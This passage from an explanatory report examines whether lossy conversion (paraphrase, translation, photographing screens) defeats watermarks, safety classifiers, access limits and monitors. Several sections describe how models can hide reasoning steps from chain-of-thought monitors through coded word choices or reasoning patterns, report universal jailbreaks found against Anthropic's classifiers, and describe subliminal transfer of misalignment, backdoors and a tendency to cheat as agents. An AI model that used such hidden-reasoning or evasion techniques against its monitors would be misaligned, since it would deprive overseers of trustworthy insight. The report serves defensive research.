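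A prompt may also have good answers that can't be turned into one another through small changes without losing quality along the way. *Sandcastles in the Storm* (Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for a story that both *Star Wars* and *The Lord of the Rings* would satisfy. Turning one into the other in small steps would produce muddled stories, which the quality oracle would reject. Such gaps between good answers would contradict an assumption of the theorem, but they wouldn't necessarily save the watermark. An attacker could still succeed by making small changes that keep the first story good, if those changes can lead to an unmarked version.

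Harel-Canada and colleagues also tested whether real walks mix. They took two answers to the same prompt, altered one of them up to 1,000 times, and asked language models which one the result came from. The models identified the origin in all 4,555 tests, although a few needed a stronger model, so the walks had clearly not mixed. But an attacker only has to remove the watermark, and a model can recognise a story by its plot even if hardly any of the original words are left. The removal rates are therefore better evidence of whether watermarks survive.

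The team measured those by attacking three watermarks with seven kinds of edit. An automated judge accepted or rejected each change, and volunteers compared the originals with some of the texts that had lost their watermarks. Adaptive, one of the three, marks only tokens where the model has several plausible options. The first two columns of figures are averages over the kinds of edit.

| Scheme | Mark removed | Mark removed, quality kept | Most effective kind of edit, quality kept |
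|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 24% | 10% | 23% |
| Meaning-based list | 44% | 17% | 49% |
| Adaptive | 10% | 4% | 18% |

Overall, the attack removed 26% of the marks, or about 10% after allowing for the volunteers' judgments. The last column is more relevant to a determined attacker, who would choose the most effective edit. The volunteers reviewed at most 20 texts for each combination, so these figures are rough. The automated judge was a weak point. Even the best one tested, which was too expensive to use in the attacks, had an F1 score of only 77.4%. Both wrongly approved and wrongly rejected changes lower this score.

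The attack can also be slow. One step that paraphrased a whole document took 213 seconds, so the 100 steps the team allowed would take about six hours per text.

An ordinary paraphrase is faster and may do more damage, as Liang and colleagues' test with ChatGPT suggests, although no human reviewers checked the quality of the paraphrases. In *Watermarking in the Sand*, an article about their theorem, Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023) accept that their attack is not the most efficient. Its advantage is that it doesn't depend on how a watermark works.

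Edelman and colleagues expect the balance to shift further towards attackers, because better models make better judges and editors but don't make text easier to watermark. Even a watermarked model can serve as the judge, since a yes-or-no answer is too short to carry a watermark. Harel-Canada and colleagues also accept that better judges could make the attack practical. They used models from early 2025 or before, so the removal rates would probably be higher today.

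### Codes that survive limited change

Weak watermarks can come with a proof. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, introduced the type of code behind most of the recent results. An error-correcting code gives a message extra structure, so that a reader can recover it after some symbols have changed. In a pseudorandom code, only someone with the key can find that structure, and to everyone else the codewords look like coin flips. A language model can use such a code as follows:

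1. A program generates a new codeword for each response.
2. The model uses the codeword's bits in place of the random numbers that would normally decide its next token.
3. The detector estimates from the text which bits the model used, and checks them for the hidden structure.

Since the codewords look random, no efficient test can tell marked from unmarked text without the key, no matter how many responses it uses. The mark therefore can't lower the text's quality in any way that such a test could measure.

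Christ and Gunn's code uses secret parity checks, each a small set of positions whose bits should add up to an even number. In unrelated text, a check holds half the time. If a check covers three positions and editing flips each bit with probability 0.1, it still holds about 76% of the time, and the detector needs about 60 independent checks to reach a z-score of 4. If editing flips each bit with probability 0.4, the check holds 50.4% of the time, and the detector needs about 250,000 checks to reach the same score. Checks that cover more positions are harder for an outsider to find, but editing breaks them more easily.

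Christ and Gunn proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that their watermark survives random substitutions in any fixed share of the bits below one half. In text with few repeated words, it also survives random deletions of any fixed share below 100%. Both guarantees require the text to be long enough and the model to have had enough real choices in writing it. If the model gives one of two options a 90% chance, its choice can match a random codeword bit at most 60% of the time, so on average at least 40% of the bits in a run of such choices are wrong before anyone edits the text.

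People and paraphrasing programs don't change words at random, so later work considers edits that an attacker chooses. Insertions and deletions are especially difficult because just one shifts every later bit. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) presents a watermark that survives a fixed share of such edits, but only in text far less predictable than ordinary writing.

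Christ, Golowich and colleagues removed that requirement in *Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025). Their watermark survives edits to up to a fixed share of the text even if the attacker has the detection key, so a provider could let anyone check for the mark without weakening this guarantee. But the proof that outsiders can't detect the mark depends on a new conjecture that cryptographers have had little time to test. The guaranteed share may also be tiny. It is roughly proportional to the seventh power of the text's unpredictability per token, so halving the unpredictability divides the share by about 128.

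Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did not need the new conjecture in *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors*. But under Christ and Gunn's assumptions, the share of edits their binary codes tolerate shrinks towards zero as the text gets longer.

Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, proved that no mark in a string of bits can reliably survive random changes to more than half of them. Replacing every bit with a coin flip changes about half and leaves a random string. A detector that recognised this string as marked would also flag other random strings, raising constant false alarms. For symbols with q possible values, the limit is 1 − 1/q, or three quarters if there are four values. Francati and colleagues also constructed codes that work at any rate of change below the limit.

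They then tested an image watermark based on a pseudorandom code. Cropping and resizing a picture barely changed how it looked but made about half of the hidden bits wrong, which is the largest error possible for the code, and the decoder consistently failed.

The information may still have been there, though, because a misaligned decoder also gets about half of the bits wrong. Reversing the crop first might have recovered the mark.

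### Why both results can be true

The impossibility theorem and the robust codes apply to different sets of changes. Suppose a provider can guarantee that the mark in a 500-word essay survives any edit to up to 25 words. The random walk changes a few words at a time and can continue past 25, where the guarantee no longer applies, although the mark may remain detectable for a while. The provider can't extend the guarantee to every essay of the same quality, because the detector would then have to flag good essays that people wrote themselves.

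Christ and colleagues accept this limit and consider only restricted changes, such as a bounded number of edits, because a strong enough attacker can always write an unmarked response from scratch. Christ and Gunn interpret the theorem as describing how much a marked model helps such an attacker. Having one good answer makes it easier to find another, so the model helps somewhat in producing unmarked text, however well its own answers are marked.

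Correcting the spelling in a long marked text might change few enough words for a guarantee to apply. A thorough paraphrase or a translation changes far more than the guarantees allow, so only measurement can show whether the mark survives. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) points out that a provider could instead put the code in a representation of the content's meaning, where rewording might change only a few symbols. If a program computed nearly the same representation before and after rewording, a guarantee could extend to faithful paraphrases, but not to a different essay that gets the same grade.

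## Which safety classifiers, monitors and access limits can laundering reach?

Laundering can't undo a check that acts before the user receives an output, but it can defeat many checks that examine copies later. Access limits work well for things too large to copy out through a camera or a chat window, such as a model's weights. They work less well for answers, because answers are small and anyone who collects enough of them can use them to train another model.

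### Stopping an answer while the model writes it

Chatbots display answers as they write them, so a gate has to judge an answer before it is complete. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic does this, starting with a constitution, which is a list of rules in ordinary language about what to allow and what to block. The chemistry rules, for example, allow explanations of high-school chemistry and block help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model writes example questions and answers for these rules, and the team translates or paraphrases some of these examples for variety. The team then trains two classifiers on the examples, one to check the user's prompt and one to check the answer as it appears.

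After each token, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the system stops the answer. It can't reverse this decision, so a single false alarm cuts off a harmless answer. If each token of a harmless answer had an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a false alarm, the system would cut off about 0.4% of harmless 400-token answers.

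The training takes this into account. If z_t is the classifier's raw score at token t, and σ converts a score into a probability, the estimate that the team trains is

p_t = (1 − ω) σ(z_t) + ω max(σ(z₁), …, σ(z_t))

The weight ω starts at 0, so the classifier first learns from every token separately, which keeps training stable. ω rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training, and then only the highest estimate so far counts, as it does when the classifier is in use.

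Sharma and colleagues tested a version of their safety classifiers meant for everyday use against automated attempts to get chemical-weapons information from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It blocked more than 95% of attempts of kinds it had not seen in training, while the model's safety training alone blocked 14%. It also refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model.

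People spent more than 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten test questions in even half the detail an unrestricted model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so this result is weak evidence of how well a usable version would resist attack. Anthropic later wrote that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for most dangerous questions. The 2025 paper reports no universal jailbreak, so the discovery may come from a later test.

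One apparent success against the prototype came from a fault in the surrounding software, which kept sending up to 128 tokens (roughly 100 words) after the classifier had triggered. A user can photograph that text. Even without such a fault, a user may see harmful text that appeared before the classifier triggered, as *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026) points out. A provider could avoid this by holding back each answer until the check is complete, but users would have to wait.

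### Judging the whole exchange

A gate can fail if content reaches it in a form it can't interpret, and interpretation often depends on context. For example, nobody can tell whether "Yes, the second one" is harmful without knowing the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaced separate prompt and answer classifiers with an exchange classifier, which reads both together. It was more robust but cost 50% more to run.

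To reduce computation, Anthropic used information that the model already produces. While a model writes, each of its layers represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the products to get a harm score. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, this takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many. Anthropic also argues that users can manipulate a model's output much more easily than its internal state.

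Training a probe to work on unfinished answers is difficult because the labels describe whole exchanges. Two answers may share a harmless opening before one becomes harmful, and ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% estimate throughout that opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead gave the most weight to the places where the probe's harm scores were highest, so it could score the opening as harmless without penalty. They also averaged its scores over 16 tokens during training so that an isolated spike would not trigger it. In use, a running average also smooths out spikes, though it probably delays some alarms by a few tokens.

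In the final system, the probe reads all traffic and sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and a weighted average of both scores decides the outcome. During a month-long background trial on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier. The table compares four versions. A serious flaw is an attack that obtained answers to more than five of eight test questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

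| System | Cost relative to the older system | Serious flaws found | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then a stronger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier together | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

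The final system clearly saves a lot of computation, and Anthropic puts what it adds at about 1%. Refusals fell by about a third in the table's like-for-like comparison. Anthropic reports a larger drop of 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the 2025 paper's sample of 5,000 conversations, where it represents about 19 extra refusals.

There are too few flaws to rank the newer systems. At the older system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce between three and four serious flaws on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 flaws in 993,000 attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate. This is better evidence that the new design helps. Experts outside the bounty programme still found universal jailbreaks for the third system, using automated tools and considerable effort.

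Other companies use similar designs. According to *Exstill* (2026), a paper on AI chips, Google DeepMind runs probes on Gemini to catch misuse for cyberattacks, and OpenAI screens GPT-5's thinking models with a fast topic classifier followed by a reasoning model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to a 2001 method of object detection, in which a first stage that needed little computation quickly dismissed most candidates. The stronger classifier checks only what the first stage passes on, so anything the first stage misses goes straight to the user.

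*Exstill* also notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning monitor asynchronously to avoid delays. The user may then have the answer before the monitor finishes, so the monitor can't be relied on to block it. It can still help OpenAI close the account, but any screenshot the user has taken will remain.

A provider can weaken its own probe by updating the model, because the probe's weights are fitted to the activations of one version. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) examines whether a probe still works after routine changes such as fine-tuning or storing the model's weights at lower precision. Laundering can't cause this problem because the probe runs before the copy exists.

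Gates also become more intrusive as they cover more subjects. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers covering cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model. They triggered in slightly under 5% of sessions, and the user then received an answer from the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, with a notice explaining the switch. The 0.05% refusal rate applied to a much narrower set of subjects and counted queries instead of sessions. By the release of Fable 5.1, Anthropic had reduced the false alarms but still expected the classifiers to block some harmless uses.

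### Checks that see only a copy

After an output leaves the provider, a check can examine only the copy that reaches it. Platforms, for example, compare uploads with lists of known harmful images, such as child abuse images that investigators have identified. The lists usually store perceptual hashes, so they can match a compressed copy but may miss a tilted photograph of a screen or a version that an AI model has redrawn. A newly generated image isn't on any list, so matching fails even if nobody launders it. A classifier that judges what the picture shows can do better in these cases because the subject is still visible.

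Laundering weakens rules about where content came from more than rules about what it contains. A platform that bans threats still has the evidence it needs when someone posts a threat as a screenshot or in translation, provided its software or moderators can read it. But to enforce a rule that AI-made videos must be labeled, the platform has to find out how the video was made. Filming the video from a screen discards the signed record of its origin, leaving only less certain evidence such as a watermark.

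Workplace data-loss prevention tools have a similar weakness. Employers use them to stop confidential files from leaving by email, upload or memory stick. Some tools read a sensitivity label in the file's metadata. Others search the text for passages from registered documents or patterns such as payment card numbers. The last digit of a card number is a checksum of the others, so a tool can dismiss nine out of ten random 16-digit numbers.

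Pasting a document into a new file may remove the label but keeps the words and numbers, so a pattern search can still find them. A photograph of the screen has no label and stores the text only as pixels. Text recognition could recover the words, but a photograph on an employee's own phone may never pass through the employer's network. A summary in new words can lose both the label and the matching passages while still revealing, for example, a planned merger. AI assistants that read company files routinely produce such summaries, and each summary has the label only if the assistant's software copies it across.

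Some employers display the user's name faintly across the screen. A photograph of the screen then includes the name, which may deter a leak or help to trace it, much as forensic marks in film soundtracks do. The displayed name doesn't help if the employee retypes the document.

These conversions don't affect the provider's own logs. If someone photographs an answer on a screen, crops the photo and translates the text, the provider still has the exact prompt and answer and knows which account received them. Anthropic keeps all traffic on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar capability for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests, which a gate examining one exchange could miss. It then deletes the data in almost all cases, so a forged document that surfaces two months later may have no record left. An investigator also has to match the copy to the log, which requires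 the kind of lookup that Krishna and colleagues tested. The log identifies an account, which may not reveal the person behind it.

### What fits through a camera

Anthropic now sells the same underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations in those fields have to apply for Mythos. An employee of an approved organisation could photograph a Mythos answer and send it to anyone. The recipient would have that answer but couldn't ask Mythos a follow-up question, because the photograph doesn't give them access to the model.

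How well an access limit works depends partly on the size of what it protects. The table assumes that a photograph can carry 3 kilobytes (about 500 words of text, or the contents of the largest standard QR code) and that someone takes one every second without a break. It also assumes 5 bytes per token, 1,000-word answers, and a model with 500 billion parameters.

| What leaves | Size | Photographs | Time |
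|---|---|---|---|
| One page of advice | 3 kilobytes | 1 | 1 second |
| 5,000 answers | 30 megabytes | 10,000 | Under 3 hours |
| A billion tokens of answers | 5 gigabytes | 1.7 million | 19 days |
| Model weights, 4 bits each | 250 gigabytes | 83 million | 2.6 years |
| Model weights, 16 bits each | 1 terabyte | 333 million | 10.6 years |

A page of advice is therefore easy to copy out, and any bandwidth limit strict enough to stop this would make the model useless. Copying the weights exactly would take more than 300 million photographs. A thief might accept a less precise copy, since companies often store weights at lower precision to save money, but that would still take 83 million. The thief would also need some way to find and correct errors in the copied weights, whereas a page of advice is usually still usable with a few misread letters.

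The camera is a poor way to extract weights because it is slow. An ordinary network connection of one gigabit per second could carry the terabyte in just over two hours. The size of the weights therefore protects them only if the provider also limits how much data can leave its computers by faster routes.

### Copying a model by training on its outputs

Someone who wants a model's abilities may not need its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains another model, called the student, to produce similar ones. The provider itself delivers the answers in a convenient form through its ordinary service. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), which carries a Reuters investigation, describes a small example. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another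 OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples to improve Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B.

Reuters notes that distillation can transfer selected skills from a leading model to a cheaper system, though it can't reproduce the model's full capabilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. This makes distillation a way to launder access limits, because a country or company that the provider refuses to serve can gain some of the model's abilities in a system where the provider's gates and logs don't apply.

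Single exchanges may look harmless. Lawfare reports Anthropic's estimate that Chinese laboratories had generated 16 million exchanges with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a heavy user could also produce over a few months. A provider therefore has to look for patterns across accounts, and its logs are more useful for this than a gate that checks one request at a time.

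In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from American models over millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. The US agencies alleged that the Chinese government was probably aware of this and that distillation is the core of the companies' development strategy. They accepted that distillation is a legitimate research technique but objected to its scale and to the use of resellers that hide customers' identities and bypass geographic restrictions.

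The advisory lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September. R1 came out in early 2025, so these two models could have contributed only to later versions. The conflicting dates don't disprove the wider accusation, but they are a reason for caution about the details.

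China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless (Xinhua, *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms*, 2026). The ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese firms. The foreign ministry also rejected the advisory (Stan, *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*, 2026). In talks in July, Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but had made no concrete commitments.

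The two governments agree that distillation is common but disagree about whether these companies did anything wrong and how much distillation helped them. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers said it was one factor alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Distillation isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs for building competing models.

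The agencies advise American companies to watch for unusual usage, share what they find, and subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers so that the data is worth less. Altering answers could harm honest customers mistaken for distillers, who would have no reason to suspect that their answers are worse. With Fable 5, Anthropic sent suspected distillation requests to Opus 4.8 and told the user. Telling the user is fairer to honest customers, but it also shows distillers which requests the classifier has flagged.

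### Do watermarks carry over into the student?

If the teacher's answers are watermarked, a student model trained on them may learn the watermark along with the skill, as one did in a test by te Lintelo and colleagues. Researchers call such a watermark radioactive. Training teaches the student to predict the teacher's next word, so if the watermark favors words on a "green list", the student learns to favor them too.

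Sander and colleagues showed in 2024 that a student model trained on watermarked text can pick up a detectable trace of the watermark. To test a suspect model, the provider counts green tokens in its output, as with an ordinary text, but can combine many answers. Suppose half of all tokens are green by chance, and a student chooses green ones 56% of the time. In a 200-token answer, the z-score would be only 1.7. Over 10,000 tokens it would be 12, and an unmarked model would score that high by chance only about once in 10³³ tests. A tiny p-value can therefore come from a weak watermark if there is enough text.

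*Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) cites p-values below 10⁻³⁰ from this research, even when the test questions differed from the training data. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025), a thesis, reports a p-value of about 10⁻²¹ after one pass through the training data and about 10⁻³⁵ after four. Q-LoRA, a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small addition, gave 10⁻¹¹, compared with 10⁻³² for full training. The test still worked when the provider could only query the suspect model and didn't know its training data, as long as at least 10% of that data was watermarked.

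A provider with the student's weights can run a more sensitive test by feeding a known training text into the student and checking, at each position, whether the student's most likely next word is green. *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking* (2025) uses the same idea to check whether a developer has trained a model on exam questions. *TextSeal* (2026) applies it to distillation, using a 3-billion-parameter student trained on a 14-billion-parameter teacher's written solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. Chinese companies often publish their weights, so American providers could use this test on many of the models in dispute if they know or can guess some of the training text.

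Rewording a model's answers can keep their watermark from passing to a student model trained on them. Translating the answers before training, as the Shanghai team did to make bilingual data, removes nearly all of any green-list watermark, so a student trained only on the translations has little to inherit. If the translating model adds its own watermark, the student may inherit that one.

For this reason, some newer marks depend less on word choice. *Asking Back* (2026) gives the teacher hidden instructions to behave in a recognisable way, and a student trained on its answers acquires the behaviour. The behaviour could survive a faithful paraphrase of those answers, but the paper didn't test this, because its paraphrasing test reworded only the users' questions. In *Radioactive Feedback* (2026), the student is trained only on the scores a marked model gives the student's answers, yet it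 still picks up a mark in how it presents answers and solves problems. The mark remained detectable after further training, but deliberate removal weakened it more.

Image models vary more in whether they pick up watermarks from their training images. *Radioactive Watermarks in Diffusion and Autoregressive Image Generative Models* (2025) found that marks carried over in some types of model but not in latent diffusion models, which compress each picture before learning from it. This compression can remove the mark before the student model learns from the picture. In one test, the detector found a mark in 100% of the original training images but in only 1% after the network had compressed and rebuilt them, which equals its false-positive rate.

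A clear inherited mark would settle only part of the dispute between Washington and Beijing. It would be strong evidence that a model had learned from marked text, but it wouldn't show whether the developer had bought that text, collected it from public websites or obtained it through fraudulent accounts. Also, Anthropic announced its text watermark in August 2026, nearly two years after the alleged campaigns began, and a student model can't inherit a mark from unmarked answers.

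## Can defenders use lossy conversion themselves?

Defenders can use lossy conversion to remove hidden signals that depend on exact words or pixel values. A paraphrase can destroy a secret message for the same reason that it destroys a watermark. Lossy conversion works much less well when the signal is in the meaning or when the sender has prepared for the conversion, and it also removes signals that the defender wants to keep.

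### The active warden

Simmons (1984), in *The Prisoners’ Problem and the Subliminal Channel*, imagined two prisoners in separate cells who want to plan an escape. The warden lets them write to each other but reads every letter and will punish them if he sees anything in code. So they have to hide the plan in letters that look innocent.

Unlike a passive warden, who only reads the mail, an active warden also changes it, so he can destroy a hidden message without finding it. If the first letters of the words spell out the plan, replacing a few words with synonyms is enough to ruin the message.

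American postal censors used lossy conversion during the Second World War. They deleted the X's that lovers put in their letters, moved the hands of watches in shipments and rephrased telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", and the reply was "is father dead or deceased?" The choice of word had apparently been a code, and the censor had scrambled it without being able to read it.

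An active warden who wants to let ordinary letters through has to preserve their meaning. If the prisoners have agreed that a letter about the weather means "tonight" and one about food means "tomorrow", the warden can't remove the hidden message by swapping in synonyms and would have to change the letter's subject.

### Hidden messages in a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this text for signs of bad behaviour. A model that could hide reasoning steps in its choice of words would escape this monitoring. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to hide steps this way in a simple task.

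The model had to give political answers that agreed with the user, whose biography contained only an indirect clue to their party. For example, a user might have been born in 1950 and liked the president elected when they were 22. The model had to work out the year, 1972, and then the party. Roger and Greenblatt assigned a different opening sentence to each of 18 possible election years. For 1972 it was "To finalize my beliefs, I will deliberate over the matter at hand". The model could use this sentence as a note of the year, while a reader would see only a pompous introduction.

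The trained model agreed with the user 80% of the time, compared with 54% for a model trained to answer directly. Opening with one of the 18 sentences chosen at random didn't help, so the gain came from the code. But even with 2,000 examples to learn from, the model didn't learn to use the code accurately in two of six training runs. The experiment shows that a model can hide reasoning this way, but it doesn't show that any model had started to do so by itself.

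Roger and Greenblatt then measured how much hidden information survives paraphrase. In most tests, GPT-4 hid a random message in an answer, the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the answer, and a decoder tried to recover the message. Before paraphrasing, some methods hid several bits per answer without noticeably lowering its quality. Afterwards, almost all of them conveyed fewer than 2 bits per answer (about 3 bits per kilobyte of text), less than the roughly 4.2 bits needed to choose among 18 elections.

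The amount that gets through varies between answers. A 30-bit message, enough for a six-character code, would also average about 2 bits if it arrived intact in 8% of answers and was lost from the rest. Small amounts can also add up. At 3 bits per kilobyte, 10,000 tokens of reasoning (about 50 kilobytes) would let through 150 bits, enough for a 128-bit encryption key. Roger and Greenblatt suggest paraphrasing at several points during the reasoning, so that the model can't build up a long hidden calculation. This is less useful against a model sending a message to an outsider, who can read the whole text.

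A very capable paraphraser might understand a hidden code and pass it on, which is why Roger and Greenblatt used a weaker model. But a weaker model can't safely reword everything. It may not know, for example, whether the order of two steps in a program matters, so it has to leave the order alone, and the order could carry a message.

Paraphrasing can also reveal whether a model is hiding anything in its reasoning. If its answers get worse when another model rewords that reasoning, it may have been relying on the exact words. Models in 2023 solved maths and logic problems about equally well after such rewording, so they probably weren't hiding their reasoning on those problems. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests adding the paraphraser only after training, because a model trained with it might learn codes that survive paraphrasing.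 If the model then performs as well as before, developers can be somewhat more confident that it has no hidden code.

As the prisoners' weather code suggests, paraphrasing has a weakness. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that messages carried by the pattern of a model's reasoning survive ordinary paraphrase better than messages carried by keywords. When the paraphraser was given the pattern to remove, the share of messages recovered fell by a further 58 to 72 percentage points, but a real defender may not know the pattern. Forbidding written reasoning altogether would close this channel, but it would also lower accuracy on a mathematics test by 28 to 43 points.

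### Cleaning adversarial images

An adversarial image contains small changes, often invisible to people, that make a classifier mislabel it. Someone could use them to get a banned picture past a platform's filter. Because the changes are faint, the platform can try to remove them before classifying the picture. Compression does this crudely by rounding off fine detail. Diffusion purification, which became prominent with the DiffPure method in 2022, adds noise to the picture and redraws it, as everyday AI editing does.

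In early tests on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures, a classifier protected by purification labelled 70.64% of attacked images correctly, compared with about 65% for the best cleaning methods that didn't use diffusion. *DiffAttack* (2023) tested purification with a stronger attack designed for it and measured only 46.88%.

The early tests were too easy partly because purification is random. An attacker normally calculates which pixel changes will mislead the classifier, but each cleaning adds different noise, so changes that work once may fail the next time. If a test doesn't account for this, its attacks may be too weak and make the defence look stronger than it is. *Adversarial Guided Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2024) cites a finding that AutoAttack, a widely used set of attacks, may misjudge defences of this kind. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based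 Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) recommended more reliable tests, but *ADBM* (2024) found that the tests of DiffPure were still insufficient and warned of a "false sense of security". *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes the original gains as overestimated.

An adaptive attacker who can run the defender's conversion, or a good imitation of it, can look for a signal that survives it, much as StegaStamp's designers did with their simulated camera. Purification should therefore be more dependable against accidental noise, or attackers who don't know about it, than against adaptive attackers, and its early scores may overstate how well it works against the latter.

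### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers who train a student model on a teacher's outputs may want to remove any unwanted influence first, but Cloud and colleagues showed in 2025 that this can be difficult. They told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random numbers, then trained a student only on the answers that contained nothing but numbers. *You Didn't Have to Say it like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) reports that the student chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Misaligned teachers passed on their misalignment in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning.

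*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling a teacher model that it loves cats shifts its activations in much the same direction whatever it is writing. The shift changes which animal it prefers and, slightly, which numbers it picks. A student model that learns to pick numbers the same way acquires a similar shift, and with it the preference for cats. When the researchers removed the shift from the teacher while it was writing, the student acquired almost none of the preference.

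This also explains why the trait mostly passes between copies of the same model. Another model represents cats differently, so the same numbers don't push it towards cats.

The first experiments tested simple preferences, but *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that student models can also pick up a new skill, a hidden backdoor and a tendency to cheat when acting as agents. The effect depended heavily on the exact set-up.

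### Does rewording the data help?

A list of random numbers has no meaning separate from its form, so there is little a paraphraser can change. Paraphrasers can change more in ordinary text, but the results are mixed.

Gisler and colleagues asked a model that favored dolphins to paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, then trained a student model on only the faithful paraphrases. The student's preference for dolphins rose by 19 points more than that of a student trained on a neutral model's paraphrases. The increase was still 18 points when the sentences insulted dolphins. Results were similar for eagles, but the effect was small for wolves and elephants and not statistically significant for owls.

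The paraphraser in this experiment had the trait itself, so the result shows that rewording can add a hidden influence. Defenders therefore need a paraphraser free of unwanted traits. The experiment is sometimes taken as a reason for pessimism about paraphrase, but it doesn't show that a neutral paraphraser would fail to remove an influence already in the text.

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing that. A teacher model that favoured a subject, such as the United Kingdom, wrote ordinary answers, and filters removed the obvious references to it. Unlike the number lists, these answers passed the preference to unrelated models. An AI judge that knew exactly what to look for flagged at most 5.8% of them. Having a different model reword every answer helped more. Across four subjects and two students, the students named the favoured subject 36% of the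 time on average after rewording, compared with 58% when the researchers had only removed a random tenth of the data. Draganov and colleagues call this reduction marginal. It is larger than that, but much of the preference remained, since students trained on clean data stayed near zero. In one of the eight cases, rewording made the preference stronger.

The preference probably survived because part of it was in the answers' meaning. In one example, the paraphraser changed "bin liners" to "trash bags", which removed a British expression but kept the choice of item. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) compared the average meaning of such a dataset with that of clean answers to the same questions. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, the method scored 0.83 at identifying the hidden subject when the researchers had a clean version of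 the teacher, and 0.46 when they didn't know the teacher. The trace was spread across the whole dataset, so a paraphraser that handles one answer at a time is unlikely to detect it.

Rewording the questions instead of the answers is also unreliable. Gisler and colleagues cite earlier research in which it reduced transfer, but in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) found that traits still passed in many of their tests. Penalising the student during training for moving away from its original word probabilities, especially early in training, worked better. With maths solutions as training data, the penalty cut the average rise in the probability of naming the teacher's animal from 3.3 to 0.85 points, and the student kept nearly all of its improvement at maths.

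But other ways of restraining a student can strengthen the transfer of traits. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) trained students on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored cats. A student that could change all its weights freely named cats 3% of the time, while one limited to a very small set of changes named them 87% of the time. The two papers don't necessarily conflict, because they used different restraints and Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer in each case. Still, their result means a dataset can look harmless in one training test and pass on a trait in another.

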